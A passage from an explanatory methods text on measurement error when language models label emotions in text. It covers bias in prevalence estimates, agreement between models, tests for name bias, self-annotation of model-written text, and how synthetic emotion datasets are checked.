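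Now take a labeller that finds 80% of the angry posts and correctly clears 90% of the rest:

| | Labelled angry | Labelled not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model labels 895 of 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%, but it labels 13.5% of them as angry when the true figure is 5%. A larger sample makes this wrong estimate look more precise, because the 95% confidence interval narrows from 11.4%–15.6% with 1,000 posts to 13.3%–13.7% with 100,000.

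The general formula is

reported share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

where the false alarm rate is the share of non-angry posts that the labeller calls angry, here 0.10. If a third of the posts were angry, the same labeller would report exactly a third, although its accuracy would be lower (86.7%). It can therefore pass a test on a dataset full of emotional posts, such as the SemEval tweets, and then report far too much anger in ordinary ones.

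Labelling errors distort trends less than levels. If the true share of angry posts doubles from 5% to 10%, the reported share rises from 13.5% to 17%, which is the right direction but much too small an increase. Comparisons between groups are reliable only if the error rates are the same in both. Suppose 5% of posts are angry in each of two forums, but the first has more swearing and the labeller correctly identifies only 85% of its calm posts, compared with 90% in the second. The reported share of angry posts will be 18.3% in the first forum and 13.5% in the second, a difference caused entirely by the labeller.

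### An example from GPT-5.5

Readers can often check published results for this problem by dividing recall by precision, which gives the ratio of reported cases to true cases. In the example above, recall is 0.80 and precision is 40/135, or 0.296, so the labeller reports 0.80 / 0.296 = 2.7 times as many cases of anger as there really are.

Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, give precision and recall for GPT-5.5 on 1,000 short scenes in which one event leaves one person with a positive emotion and another with a negative one. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes without naming any emotion, and two people labelled them. For each scene, the annotator picks one of five positive emotions for the first person and one of five negative emotions for the second. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro F1 of the seven language models tested, at 0.67. These are the counts that its precision and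 recall imply:

| Emotion | Human labels | GPT-5.5 labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 221 | 502 | 0.59 |
| Pride | 166 | 203 | 0.74 |
| Excitement | 187 | 155 | 0.74 |
| Gratitude | 225 | 86 | 0.53 |
| Joy | 201 | 54 | 0.31 |
| Embarrassment | 210 | 281 | 0.82 |
| Anger | 253 | 267 | 0.70 |
| Fear | 199 | 193 | 0.89 |
| Sadness | 174 | 145 | 0.70 |
| Disgust | 164 | 114 | 0.73 |

GPT-5.5 found relief in half of the scenes, more than twice as often as people did, and found joy only about a quarter as often as people did. It missed 72 angry people and wrongly labeled 86 others as angry, so its total for anger is nearly right even though many of the individual labels are wrong. It had a much higher F1 for embarrassment than for anger, but its total for embarrassment was much less accurate.

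Ambiguity between joy and relief can't account for all 290 scenes that GPT-5.5 wrongly labelled relief. Some scenes could reasonably count as either, and joy was the emotion on which the two human annotators agreed least. But they chose the same positive emotion in 84% of scenes and disagreed on only about 160.

Running GPT-5.5 again might not reveal the problem, since it could choose relief for the same 502 scenes every time.

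### Changing the prompt or the model

In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) tested whether a good F1 score rules out systematic error in labels of political comments. They had four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) relabel 2,459 human-coded replies to YouTube videos, using five prompts each. One prompt followed the human coders' instructions, three were GPT-4o's rewrites of that prompt (one changed only the punctuation), and the fifth used another team's instructions for the same concepts. The detailed results are for one concept, whether a reply is rational.

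The choice of model and prompt hardly affected the usual scores. Of the paper's 19 combinations, 16 had an accuracy of 84% or 85%, and macro F1 for the three larger models was between 0.63 and 0.73. The share of replies labelled rational varied much more. It differed significantly from the human share in all but four combinations, which all used Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o and Qwen labelled too few replies rational with the original instructions and every rewrite of them, while the other team's instructions led the models to label more replies rational. Rewording the prompt had much less effect than changing the model.

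The models also differed from people in which replies they called rational, and this changed the answer to the research question. The human labels show no significant link between rationality and whether the video was satire. Every combination of model and prompt rated replies to satire as more rational, and for most combinations the link differed significantly from the human result. A researcher with only the model labels would probably have published a finding that the human labels don't support.

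F1 can't detect this because it doesn't depend on which videos the errors come from. Ten replies wrongly labelled rational lower F1 by the same amount whether five come from each kind of video or all ten come from satire, but only the second pattern creates a link between the rational label and satire.

Across all their concepts, Stolwijk and colleagues found no significant relationship between a combination's F1 and its bias, which they measured as the distance between its labels' correlation with satire and that of the human labels. For rationality, the combinations with higher F1 were even more biased. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the human correlation is close to zero and a model that labelled replies at random would produce a similar one, so the worst annotators look unbiased on this measure. They also chose to present rationality because it illustrated their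 findings most clearly. Still, picking the model with the best F1 does not protect against this kind of bias.

Even a label's name can affect how accurately a model applies it. Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Emotion Recognition with ChatGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on four collections of dialogue. On one of them, a set of acted conversations, the model's F1 for "happy" was only 0.22. When they renamed the label "happiness", with no further training, F1 rose to 0.43. A likely reason is that another of the four collections used the word "happiness", and the model scored 0.94 on it there. Under the old name, the model found only a fifth of the lines that human annotators had labelled happy, but it used the label 0.83 times as often as they did, so its estimate of how common happiness was would have been only a little low.

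GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, was not very repeatable. Two runs on dialogue from the television series *Friends* agreed with a kappa of 0.65. It was more consistent in which emotions it labelled poorly. Without fine-tuning, its F1 on another set of *Friends* dialogue was 0.51 for "joyful" but 0.03 for "peaceful" and 0 for "powerful". Across all the labels and datasets, F1 before fine-tuning correlated at 0.81 with F1 afterwards, so its weakest emotions mostly stayed the same.

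### When two models agree

A common check is to label a sample with a second model and report how often the two agree. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if the models make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, 5% of posts are angry. If two models each find 80% of the angry posts and correctly label 90% of the rest as not angry, kappa between them is only 0.20 when their errors are independent, but 1 when they make exactly the same errors. In both cases each model is 89.5% accurate and reports 13.5% anger, so the higher agreement comes entirely from shared mistakes. A majority vote of three such models would lower the reported share to 7.1% if their errors were independent, but leave it at 13.5% if their errors were the same.

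The rationality labels suggest that real models share many of their errors. Twenty annotators with 85% accuracy and independent errors would all match the human label on only about 4% of replies (0.85^20 ≈ 0.04). In fact, all 20 combinations matched it on about 20%, presumably the easy ones. With independent errors, at least 13 of the 20 would also match the human label on nearly every reply, but this happened on only about 80% of them. On the rest, many of the combinations chose the opposite label from the human coder. Stolwijk and colleagues simulated several explanations, and the one that fit best assumed that some replies are easy and that the models share a typical answer on the others, from which each combination departs at random.

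That pattern could also arise if the human coders made mistakes that the models avoided. The simulation is evidence that the models differ from people in similar ways, but it can't show whose labels are right.

More recent models agree fairly well with one another. In *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)*, Chen (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label 186,642 sentences spoken by public figures, mostly in interviews, as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-5.5 then labelled a sample of 1,863 of them. The two models agreed on 75.9% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.63.

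One model answered "positive" and the other "negative" on only 30 sentences. In the other disagreements, about 420 of them, one model answered "neutral" and the other did not. The two models would report the same share of neutral sentences if each had answered "neutral" in half of these cases, but their shares would differ by more than 22 percentage points if the same model had done so every time. Agreement would be 75.9% either way, so anyone who plans to report shares should also compare the two models' totals. Two people are labelling about 400 of the sentences for Chen, which should help show which model is closer to human readers.

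Emotion labels for counselling chats gave similar results. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, had three models label 705 messages from people seeking support, using a list of 38 emotions:

| Models | Same emotion | Kappa | Same polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.9% | 0.68 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 67.2% | 0.64 | 81.8% |
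| Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.2% | 0.62 | 79.0% |

Some disagreements were between near-synonyms, and counting those as matches raises agreement to 74–81%. Gong and colleagues then used Luna for their full dataset, since it agreed with the other two models about as well as they agreed with each other and cost roughly a twentieth as much as Opus. This agreement is a good reason to think Luna can stand in for Opus, but it is weak evidence that any of the three is accurate, because the comparison included no human labels.

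These kappas are at least twice what human raters reached for anger in GoEmotions, although those raters had different texts and a different list of labels. When models agree with one another much more than people do, it is probably because they have learned some of the same habits as well as being less careless.

If each message has one correct polarity, at least one of two models is wrong whenever they differ. Opus and Gemini differed on 21% of messages, so their error rates must average at least 10.5%. Agreement between models does not set an upper limit on their error rates.

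### Too negative or too neutral

Several studies have found that models see more negative emotion than people do. The GoEmotions experiment by Inoshita and colleagues is the most detailed of them. These are the differences, in percentage points, between how often each model used a label and how often the human raters did:

| Label | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
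| Disapproval | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 |
| Annoyance | +9.7 | +10.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Anger | +7.2 | +4.4 | +13.2 | +1.9 |
| Amusement | +9.7 | +15.3 | +9.0 | +2.1 |
| Neutral | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 |

Three of the four models overused disapproval and underused neutral. The main text of the paper puts the shortfall in neutral at 12 to 14 points for all three, but its full results give only 3.8 for Claude. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, overused neutral more than any other label. On the same comments, Llama's and Qwen3-8B's shares of neutral labels would differ by about 30 points, so a researcher who switched from one model to the other halfway through a project would see what looked like a large change in public mood.

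The three models also overused some positive labels, such as amusement, because they gave more labels per comment than people did. But they added more negative labels than positive ones. Across all categories, GPT-5.4-mini gave about 0.44 more negative labels per comment than people did, and 0.19 more positive ones. The figures were 0.68 and 0.42 for Llama, and 0.40 and 0.30 for Claude, whose tilt towards the negative was fairly mild.

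"Too many" here means more than the GoEmotions raters gave. Some of the extra labels are correct if those raters overlooked disapproval that other readers would notice. This is a real possibility, since the American evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the GoEmotions ones. But it is hard to believe that the raters overlooked disapproval in 27% of comments, as Llama's labels would imply.

Results are similar for persuasive writing. Greschner and Klinger (2025), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, compared human and model labels for the emotions in German arguments. With every model and prompt they tried, recall for anger and fear was high and precision was low. Falcon and GPT-4o mini mostly overused fear, and Llama overused anger. The human annotators didn't agree well with each other, so the gold labels are noisy. But such noise would tend to lower recall as well as precision, and high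 recall with low precision means that the models used these labels more often than people did.

A plausible explanation is that models respond to the subject of an argument. For example, a model may label an argument about nuclear waste "fear" because it mentions danger, even if most readers feel no fear.

Some language models err towards neutral rather than negative, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. The precision and recall that Wake and colleagues report for the model before fine-tuning imply that it used "neutral" 1.3 to 2.2 times as often as the human annotators on three sets of dialogue. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which required exactly one label for each line. The GoEmotions prompt called for every emotion that applied and kept "neutral" for texts with none, which makes neutral harder to choose. But Qwen3-8B overused neutral with that prompt, so the model matters too. Researchers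 therefore have to measure the direction of error for each combination of model, prompt and kind of text, and they can use human labels for a sample to correct the totals.

### Gender and race

Like the false alarms in the forum with more swearing, an error that depends on who a text is about can distort comparisons between groups of people. Researchers can test for it without gold labels. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018, contains 8,640 sentences built from templates, such as "Alonzo feels miserable". Many of the sentences differ only in the person's name or gender, so a consistent difference between their scores is an error, whatever the right score is.

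Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, asked four small models to rate the intensity of the emotion in these sentences from 1 to 100. All four gave marginally higher scores when the person was female. The differences by race had no common direction. In this table, a positive number means a higher average score for African American names than for European American ones:

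| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −4.3 | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | +0.1 | −3.5 |

Most of these gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and some are probably noise. The largest, TinyLlama's −4.3 for anger, comes mainly from the word "displeasing", which the model rated at 44 with African American names and 80 with European American ones. Without that word, the gap shrinks to about −0.8. Llama's gap of −3.5 for sadness is more worrying, since a researcher who used Llama to compare how sad two groups seemed would find a difference even if their words were identical.

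All four models are small and out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Names in short template sentences are only one way a text can suggest who someone is. Dialect and subject matter can too, but they are harder to test because changing them can also change the emotion. Any project can easily try a name swap on its own texts by labeling a few hundred posts, changing the names and pronouns, labeling them again, and comparing the totals.

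## When a model labels text it wrote itself

Nearly all the texts discussed so far were written by people, but many projects now have a model write the texts as well as label them. A company training an emotion classifier might ask a model for a thousand angry messages and a thousand grateful ones, because that costs far less than collecting real messages and paying people to read them. A chatbot developer might want to know whether the bot's replies sound calm. In both cases the cheapest option is to have the model label its own text, which is called self-annotation.

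### Three labels for one text

A text that a model writes on request can have three emotion labels. The intended emotion is the one in the request, and the perceived emotion is again the one readers find in the text. The recovered emotion is the label the same model gives when later shown the text and asked what emotion it expresses. For example, a model asked for two contented sentences might write "The shelves are up. They're holding."

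| Label | Source | This text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion | the request | contentment |
| Perceived emotion | a vote among readers | neutral |
| Recovered emotion | the same model, asked to label the text | contentment |

"Intended" here means only that the instruction asked for the emotion, not that the model felt anything or had a purpose of its own. The instruction is on record, whereas researchers had to ask human writers what they meant. A chatbot's reply to an ordinary question has no intended emotion unless someone asked for one.

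Knowing which emotion a model was asked to express doesn't tell a researcher which emotion readers will see in the text. In *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 write sentences from keywords. They specified the emotion with a word, an emoji, or a position on the valence, arousal and dominance scales, given in words or numbers. People agreed more that the sentences conveyed the requested emotion when the request used a word such as "angry" than when it used the scales, especially the numerical ones. How strongly a sentence conveyed the emotion also depended on the model and the emotion.

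Comparing the intended and perceived emotions shows how well a model writes emotional text, and comparing the perceived and recovered ones shows how well it labels that text. Comparing the intended and recovered emotions shows only whether the model is consistent with itself, but this comparison is tempting because it doesn't require human readers.

### How a model can agree with itself and be wrong

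Suppose a model is asked to write 100 short notes about parcels, 50 angry and 50 joyful. By some accident of training, it sets the angry notes on a Tuesday and the joyful ones on a Thursday, and the two sets differ in no other way. Readers find all 100 notes neutral. One of the angry notes, for example, reads "The parcel came on Tuesday. There were two boxes."

When the model labels the notes, the association between Tuesday and anger that shaped its writing also shapes its labelling, so it labels every Tuesday note "anger" and every Thursday note "joy". Every label matches the intended emotion but is wrong about what readers perceive.

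A real model is unlikely to have such a neat private code, but a weaker version is plausible. A model might use a stock phrase whenever it writes about contentment, then treat that phrase as a sign of contentment when it labels text, even though most readers barely notice it.

A little arithmetic shows how little self-agreement can establish. Let p be the share of texts in which readers perceive the intended emotion, and s the share in which the model recovers it. The share on which the model and the readers agree must then lie between these limits:

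p + s − 1 ≤ agreement with readers ≤ 1 − |p − s|

For the parcel notes, none of the requested labels match the readers' (p = 0) and the model reproduces all of them (s = 1), so its agreement with readers must be 0. If s is 0.95, agreement with readers is always within five percentage points of p. High self-agreement therefore means that the model's labels are about as accurate as the labels in the requests, but it doesn't measure how accurate those were.

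Using a separate classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A classifier trained on half of the parcel notes, with the requests as labels, would learn the link between Tuesdays and the labels and score perfectly on the other half. Asking for the label in the same conversation as the text also gives a meaningless result, because the request is still visible to the model.

Self-annotation can also make a model's text seem worse than it is, because the model may be better at writing an angry message than at recognising one. Low self-agreement is a useful warning that the text or the label is wrong, but only readers can show which.

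### GPT-4.1 and its readers

Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026), in *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, collected all three labels for the same texts. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They took transcripts of clips about ten seconds long from YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews. Each already had one of seven human labels: disappointment, disgust, confusion, neutral, contentment, joy or surprise.
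2. A model removed the emotional expressions from the transcript and changed as little else as possible.
3. The same model then added expressions of a target emotion, which was always the transcript's original label. The prompt told it not to name the emotion.
4. Five people each chose one of the seven labels for the result, and the most common choice became the perceived emotion.
5. The model that had written the text labelled it too.

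They did this with five models. People labelled 277 rewritten texts from each one, or 1,385 in all. Four scores compare the labels in pairs, and these are GPT-4.1's, as macro F1:

| Score | What it compares | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Emotion Recognition Score | the model's label for the original transcript with the dataset's label | 0.49 |
| Generated Emotion Recognition Score | the model's label for its own text with the readers' label | 0.74 |
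| Emotion Generation Score | the target with the readers' label | 0.72 |
| Emotion Consistency Score | the target with the model's label for its own text | 0.77 |

GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 135 of the 277 original transcripts and on about 208 of its own rewrites of them. Different people labelled the two sets, which may explain part of the gap, but the more likely reason is that the rewrites state outright emotions that the speakers had only hinted at. A model's good score on its own text is therefore a poor guide to how well it will label what people write.

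The total scores for readers and model are close. Readers perceived the target emotion in 205 texts, and GPT-4.1 recovered it in 214. The results for each emotion differ more:

| Target emotion | Texts | Readers perceived it | GPT-4.1 recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| Disgust | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Confusion | 17 | 14 | 17 |
| Neutral | 66 | 56 | 44 |
| Contentment | 68 | 32 | 46 |
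| Joy | 32 | 25 | 24 |
| Surprise | 12 | 10 | 10 |

GPT-4.1 labelled too many of its own texts "contentment", including at least 14 where the readers' vote favoured another label. One of these was about a preference for light-hearted stories, to which GPT-4.1 had added that such stories bring "a gentle smile or a comforting warmth". All five readers chose "neutral", presumably because they took the phrase to describe the books and not the speaker's mood. Jafari and colleagues present this text as one where the emotional wording fits the content well, but it fails as an example of perceived emotion.

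GPT-4.1 erred in the opposite direction on neutral texts. Readers agreed that 56 of the 66 were neutral, but GPT-4.1 labelled only 44 neutral and found some emotion in the other 22. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the model to make the text "more emotional" even when the target emotion was neutral. GPT-4.1 might have added a trace of feeling that it then detected and most readers missed. But it had labelled only 26 of the 66 original neutral transcripts as neutral, so it seems to find emotion too readily in people's words as well. Three of the four models tested on GoEmotions had the same tendency.

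GPT-4.1's labels and the readers' labels matched the target about equally often, but they disagreed with each other on a fair number of texts. The published figures imply that only GPT-4.1's label was a match on between 22 and 39 texts, and only the readers' label on between 13 and 30.

The choice of label also changes how common each emotion appears to be. Contentment was requested about twice as often as joy (68 texts to 32), but by the readers' votes joy was slightly more common (44 to 38). A developer who used the requested emotions as training labels would teach a classifier that many texts readers find joyful or neutral are contented.

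The readers' labels are also imperfect. Contentment overlaps with both joy and neutral, and the readers agreed only moderately on GPT-4.1's texts, with an alpha of 0.45. Two votes out of five could decide a label. For example, when GPT-4.1 rewrote a reviewer's account of a novel about a woman who kills and eats her former lovers, two readers chose contentment and the other three chose joy, surprise and neutral, one each.

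The first rewriting step didn't always neutralise the text. In a separate check, readers found only 54 of 84 such rewrites from GPT-4.1 neutral, and thought nine of the others expressed confusion. Some of the confusion that readers and GPT-4.1 found in the finished texts probably came from the original speaker.

### Does the writer have an advantage?

If private cues were important, models should usually recover their own target emotions better than readers do. These are the macro F1 scores for both comparisons across all five models:

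| Model | Target and readers | Target and the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Only the two strongest models did better than readers, and not by much. The other three were worse at recovering the emotion they had been told to express than strangers were. The simplest explanation is that they are weak annotators of any text, including their own. They also did worst on the original transcripts. So there is little sign here of a strong private code, although the results can't rule out a weak one in the larger models. A fairer test would have an equally capable model label GPT-4.1's texts, to see whether GPT-4.1 still came out ahead. (Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, is a separate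 matter, because labelling an emotion involves no judgement of quality.)

Self-consistency would have been a poor way to rank these models as writers. It puts GPT-4o mini third, but the readers' labels put it last, just behind Mistral NeMo.

The two recognition scores and the consistency score had an average correlation of 0.95 with one another, but only 0.73 with the generation score. Jafari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that recognising emotion and writing it are distinct abilities, and that neither recognition nor self-consistency can stand in for asking readers.

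The advice is sensible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it because each is based on only five models. With five points, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98. The gap also depends on the scoring. For these correlations, Jafari and colleagues used scores that penalise a mistake less when the two emotions are similar. This raises nearly all the generated-text scores above 0.9 and leaves little difference between models. With plain macro F1 scores, the two averages are about 0.97 and 0.89. The individual texts are better evidence against self-annotation than the correlations are.

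*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Emotional Text Generation in LLMs* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, found an automatic score that tracks readers' judgments much more closely. It compared 13 automatic metrics with human evaluations of text from five models. The best metric, a recognition score from GPT-5 nano with one labelled example in its prompt, correlated with the human results at above 0.99. Another metric based on the same model correlated negatively. A capable model clearly isn't enough, since the same model can produce a very good metric or a misleading one depending on what it has to judge. If these correlations again compare average scores for five models, the best metric is good evidence about which model writes more recognisable emotion, but it could still mislabel many individual texts.

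### Readers find more than the requested emotion

Readers in that experiment had to choose a single label. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) let their readers report several emotions at once, and compared the answers with an automatic scorer's. The researchers steered the model toward an emotion by changing its internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, rather than by asking for the emotion in the prompt.

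The method is called activation steering. Diallo and colleagues ran GoEmotions comments through a modified version of Llama 3 8B and recorded its average activations for each emotion. To get a direction for fear, they subtracted the average for the other emotions from the average for fear. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of this difference to its activations at every layer:

new activation = old activation + λ × (average for fear − average for the other emotions)

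The number λ sets the strength. They used eight values from 0 to 0.35, because stronger steering often made the text incoherent.

The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, for each of six emotions at each strength. The 190 readers, all with English as their first language, each rated the 48 texts for one prompt. They gave each text a separate score from 0 to 7 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

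Steering worked for five of the six emotions. Average ratings of disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at full strength, and ratings of fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger ratings rose less, from 0.91 to 3.10. Surprise ratings fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18.

Readers also perceived emotions other than the target. They gave texts steered towards anger higher ratings for disgust and sadness, and texts steered towards fear higher ratings for sadness. The automatic scorer's score for the target emotion mostly rose, while its scores for the others stayed level or fell. Diallo and colleagues conclude that emotions overlap more in human perception than in the scorer's output.

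DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, scored the texts. Someone else had fine-tuned it to recognise emotions, with a reported accuracy of 66% on a balanced test. The comparison is therefore evidence about a dedicated classifier rather than self-annotation. The Llama model that wrote the texts judged only how comprehensible they were, and its ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength as the readers' ratings.

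Some of the contrast between the readers and the classifier comes from the format of their answers. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its labels, so when its score for fear is close to 1, its scores for the other emotions must be close to 0. Readers rated each emotion separately and could give 5 for fear and 4 for sadness. A classifier that also scored each emotion separately might have found more overlap between them.

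The classifier wasn't always good at detecting the target emotion either. When the model was steered towards anger, the anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A developer who relied on the classifier would have concluded that steering towards anger produces disgust, although the readers did perceive more anger.

Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.78 between human and automatic emotion ratings (the abstract mistakenly calls them quality ratings), and suggest that automatic scoring can replace much of the human work. For each emotion, the correlation compares two series of eight averages, one for each steering strength. Any two series that rise with strength will correlate, so the figure mainly shows that the classifier can tell strongly steered text from unsteered text. It does not establish whether the classifier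 can label a single message correctly, which is harder. Even human readers were inconsistent on single texts. The reliability of one reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that steering affected, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten readers.

### Who checks the labels in a synthetic dataset?

Several groups have used models to generate whole emotion datasets, both text and labels. Some argue that this improves on human labelling. Kaplan, De Castro Carneiro and Wermter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Effective Datasets for Emotion Recognition in Conversations?*, start from the idea that only whoever expresses an emotion can fully recognise it. Human annotators disagree about other people's conversations, so Kaplan and colleagues had Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, write each line of dialogue together with its emotion label.

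The idea makes sense for people, but it doesn't obviously carry over to Vicuna. The characters in the dialogue have no feelings that Vicuna could report, so the label is more generated text, which may fit the line well or badly. In one generated conversation, based on the television series *Friends*, Chandler has taken a job as a janitor and asks the others to keep it quiet. Vicuna labels his line "anger". Many readers would probably hear fear, or embarrassment, which isn't on the list of labels. Kaplan and colleagues don't report having human readers check the labels.

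In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, Inoshita and Harada (2025) describe a dataset called PersonaGen. They invented people by combining traits such as age, job, personality type, religion and income, and put each person in a situation, such as chatting with a doctor online from a hospital waiting room. They then had GPT-4.1 mini write one or two sentences in that person's voice to express a given emotion. A second model, GPT-4o, rated how well each text matched the emotion, and the ratings were generally high.

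This isn't strictly self-annotation, because GPT-4o didn't write the texts, but both models come from OpenAI and may well share habits. Even a model from another company is less independent than it seems: *Too Categorical to be Human* found that typical descriptions of a given emotion are more alike across model families than across groups of people. Rating a match is also easier than choosing a label. A reader who would have called a text "neutral" might still agree that it is mildly joyful when asked about joy.

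Inoshita and Harada also trained a small classifier on 80% of the texts, with the requested emotions as labels, and tested it on the rest. It reached an F1 of 0.80, although it often confused joy with "pleasure", another of the seven categories. They take this as evidence that the texts express distinct emotions. The result shows that texts written for the same emotion have something in common, but this need not be the emotion itself, since a classifier would have reached an F1 of 1 on the parcel notes.

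In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used Qwen3-32B to sort 300,000 Reddit comments into six emotions and neutral. The model then rewrote neutral comments to add an emotion and wrote about 60,000 new posts modelled on the emotional ones. It also labelled the rewritten and new texts, so all the labels in the resulting set of about 400,000 texts come from Qwen3-32B. Each machine-written text is labelled with the emotion the model identified in it, rather than the emotion the text was meant to express.

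Relabelling caught some failures. About 22% of the rewritten comments in the final dataset are labelled neutral, so Qwen3-32B often found no emotion in text it had just rewritten. Some of these comments were probably too bland to carry emotion, and the prompt allowed the model to return such comments unchanged. But relabelling can't catch errors that the model makes consistently. One post in the dataset reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" and is labelled "sadness".

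Zhang and Zhong use the dataset to study how models represent emotion internally. They acknowledge a risk of "classifier circularity", because Qwen models both produced the labels and were among the models tested. They report 79% accuracy for Qwen3-8B when prompted to label the texts, but this measures only how often it agreed with the larger Qwen model that produced the labels.

The fourth dataset did have some human checking. In *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, act out conversations between a therapist and a client. The same model then turned them into 3,013 multiple-choice questions about what someone feels or how best to respond, each with a correct answer and an explanation. The paper calls the labels "consistent by construction" because the model that invents a scenario also decides its emotion.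 The labels are indeed consistent, in the same way as those in the parcel notes.

They inspected 50 of the questions, under 2% of the total. Two annotators judged whether each label and explanation suited the scenario, and agreed with a kappa of 0.78. The inspection revealed problems, including labels that suited the scenario no better than one of the wrong answers, and they used these findings to improve the prompts and filters. Even if all 50 had been faultless, up to about 6% of the whole set, or some 175 questions, could plausibly have been wrong. The annotators could also see the proposed answer. A stricter check would have hidden it and asked them to choose one themselves.

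More thorough checking is possible. For *Too Categorical to be Human*, researchers wrote roughly five scenarios for each of 15 emotions and used GPT-4o to expand each set to more than 20. Eight hired annotators then checked the scenarios, with two assigned to each, and wrote replacements for those they rejected. Two members of the research team edited the resulting 294 scenarios and cut them to 270. The finished set is less than a tenth the size of Sreedar and colleagues' dataset, which helps to explain why few projects check this carefully.

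### Tests on human text

A synthetic dataset can be useful even if some of its labels are wrong. Researchers can test this by training a classifier on the dataset and checking how well it does on text written by people. Testing on human text is necessary because classifiers don't transfer reliably between human and machine text, as *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) found.

PersonaGen did badly as a source of training data. Inoshita and Harada generated a new set of tweet-style texts, 500 for each of six emotions, trained a classifier on them and tested it on real tweets. Its F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.57 for the same kind of classifier trained on real tweets and about 0.17 for random guessing among six equally common labels. The 0.80 on synthetic text was for a slightly different list of emotions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.32, but the difference is too large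 for the list to explain all of it.

The test probably exaggerates the weakness of the synthetic data. The real tweets have the same six categories as the *CARER* tweets and probably come from the same collection. Careful readers often can't reproduce that collection's hashtag labels. A classifier trained on the real tweets could learn the quirks of those labels, an advantage that one trained on PersonaGen didn't have.

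Kaplan and colleagues used synthetic data to supplement human-labelled data instead of replacing it. They trained three kinds of classifier on Vicuna's dialogues, trained them further on one of three human-labelled collections of acted or televised conversation, and tested them on that same collection. These classifiers scored higher than ones trained only on the human labels in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average and 3.1 at most.

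The gain is small but seems real. But the significance tests overstate it, because they rank the classifiers on nine test sets, six of which consist of Vicuna's dialogues, and classifiers trained on such dialogues do better on them. The gain also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since some of it could come from exposure to the format of conversations and the names of the characters. Training on the same dialogues with the labels shuffled would show how much the labels contributed.

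Sreedar and colleagues trained four open models on their questions and tested them on EmoBench, a set of about 400 questions that experts wrote and labelled by hand. These are the shares of correct answers before and after training:

| Model | Understanding emotions, before | After | Choosing a response, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
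| Gemma 7B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

(The abstract gives Mistral's score for understanding after training as 20.5%, but the detailed results have 15.5%.)

Only the two models that started lowest on understanding emotions improved much. Qwen2.5, already the best of the four, scored slightly lower on understanding after training on 3,000 synthetic questions. Llama originally scored 0.13 on choosing a response, well below the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format. Sreedar and colleagues note that training made the models' output format more reliable. Much of Llama's improvement may therefore come from learning how to answer, which it could have learned from questions on any subject.

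## How machine-written text differs, and whether models favour their own

Suppose a model writes 1,000 customer service replies, then labels far too many of them "calm". The replies might use phrasing that misleads any annotator, or the model might treat its own writing differently from other writing. Labelling them with another company's model would help only in the second case.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on the other

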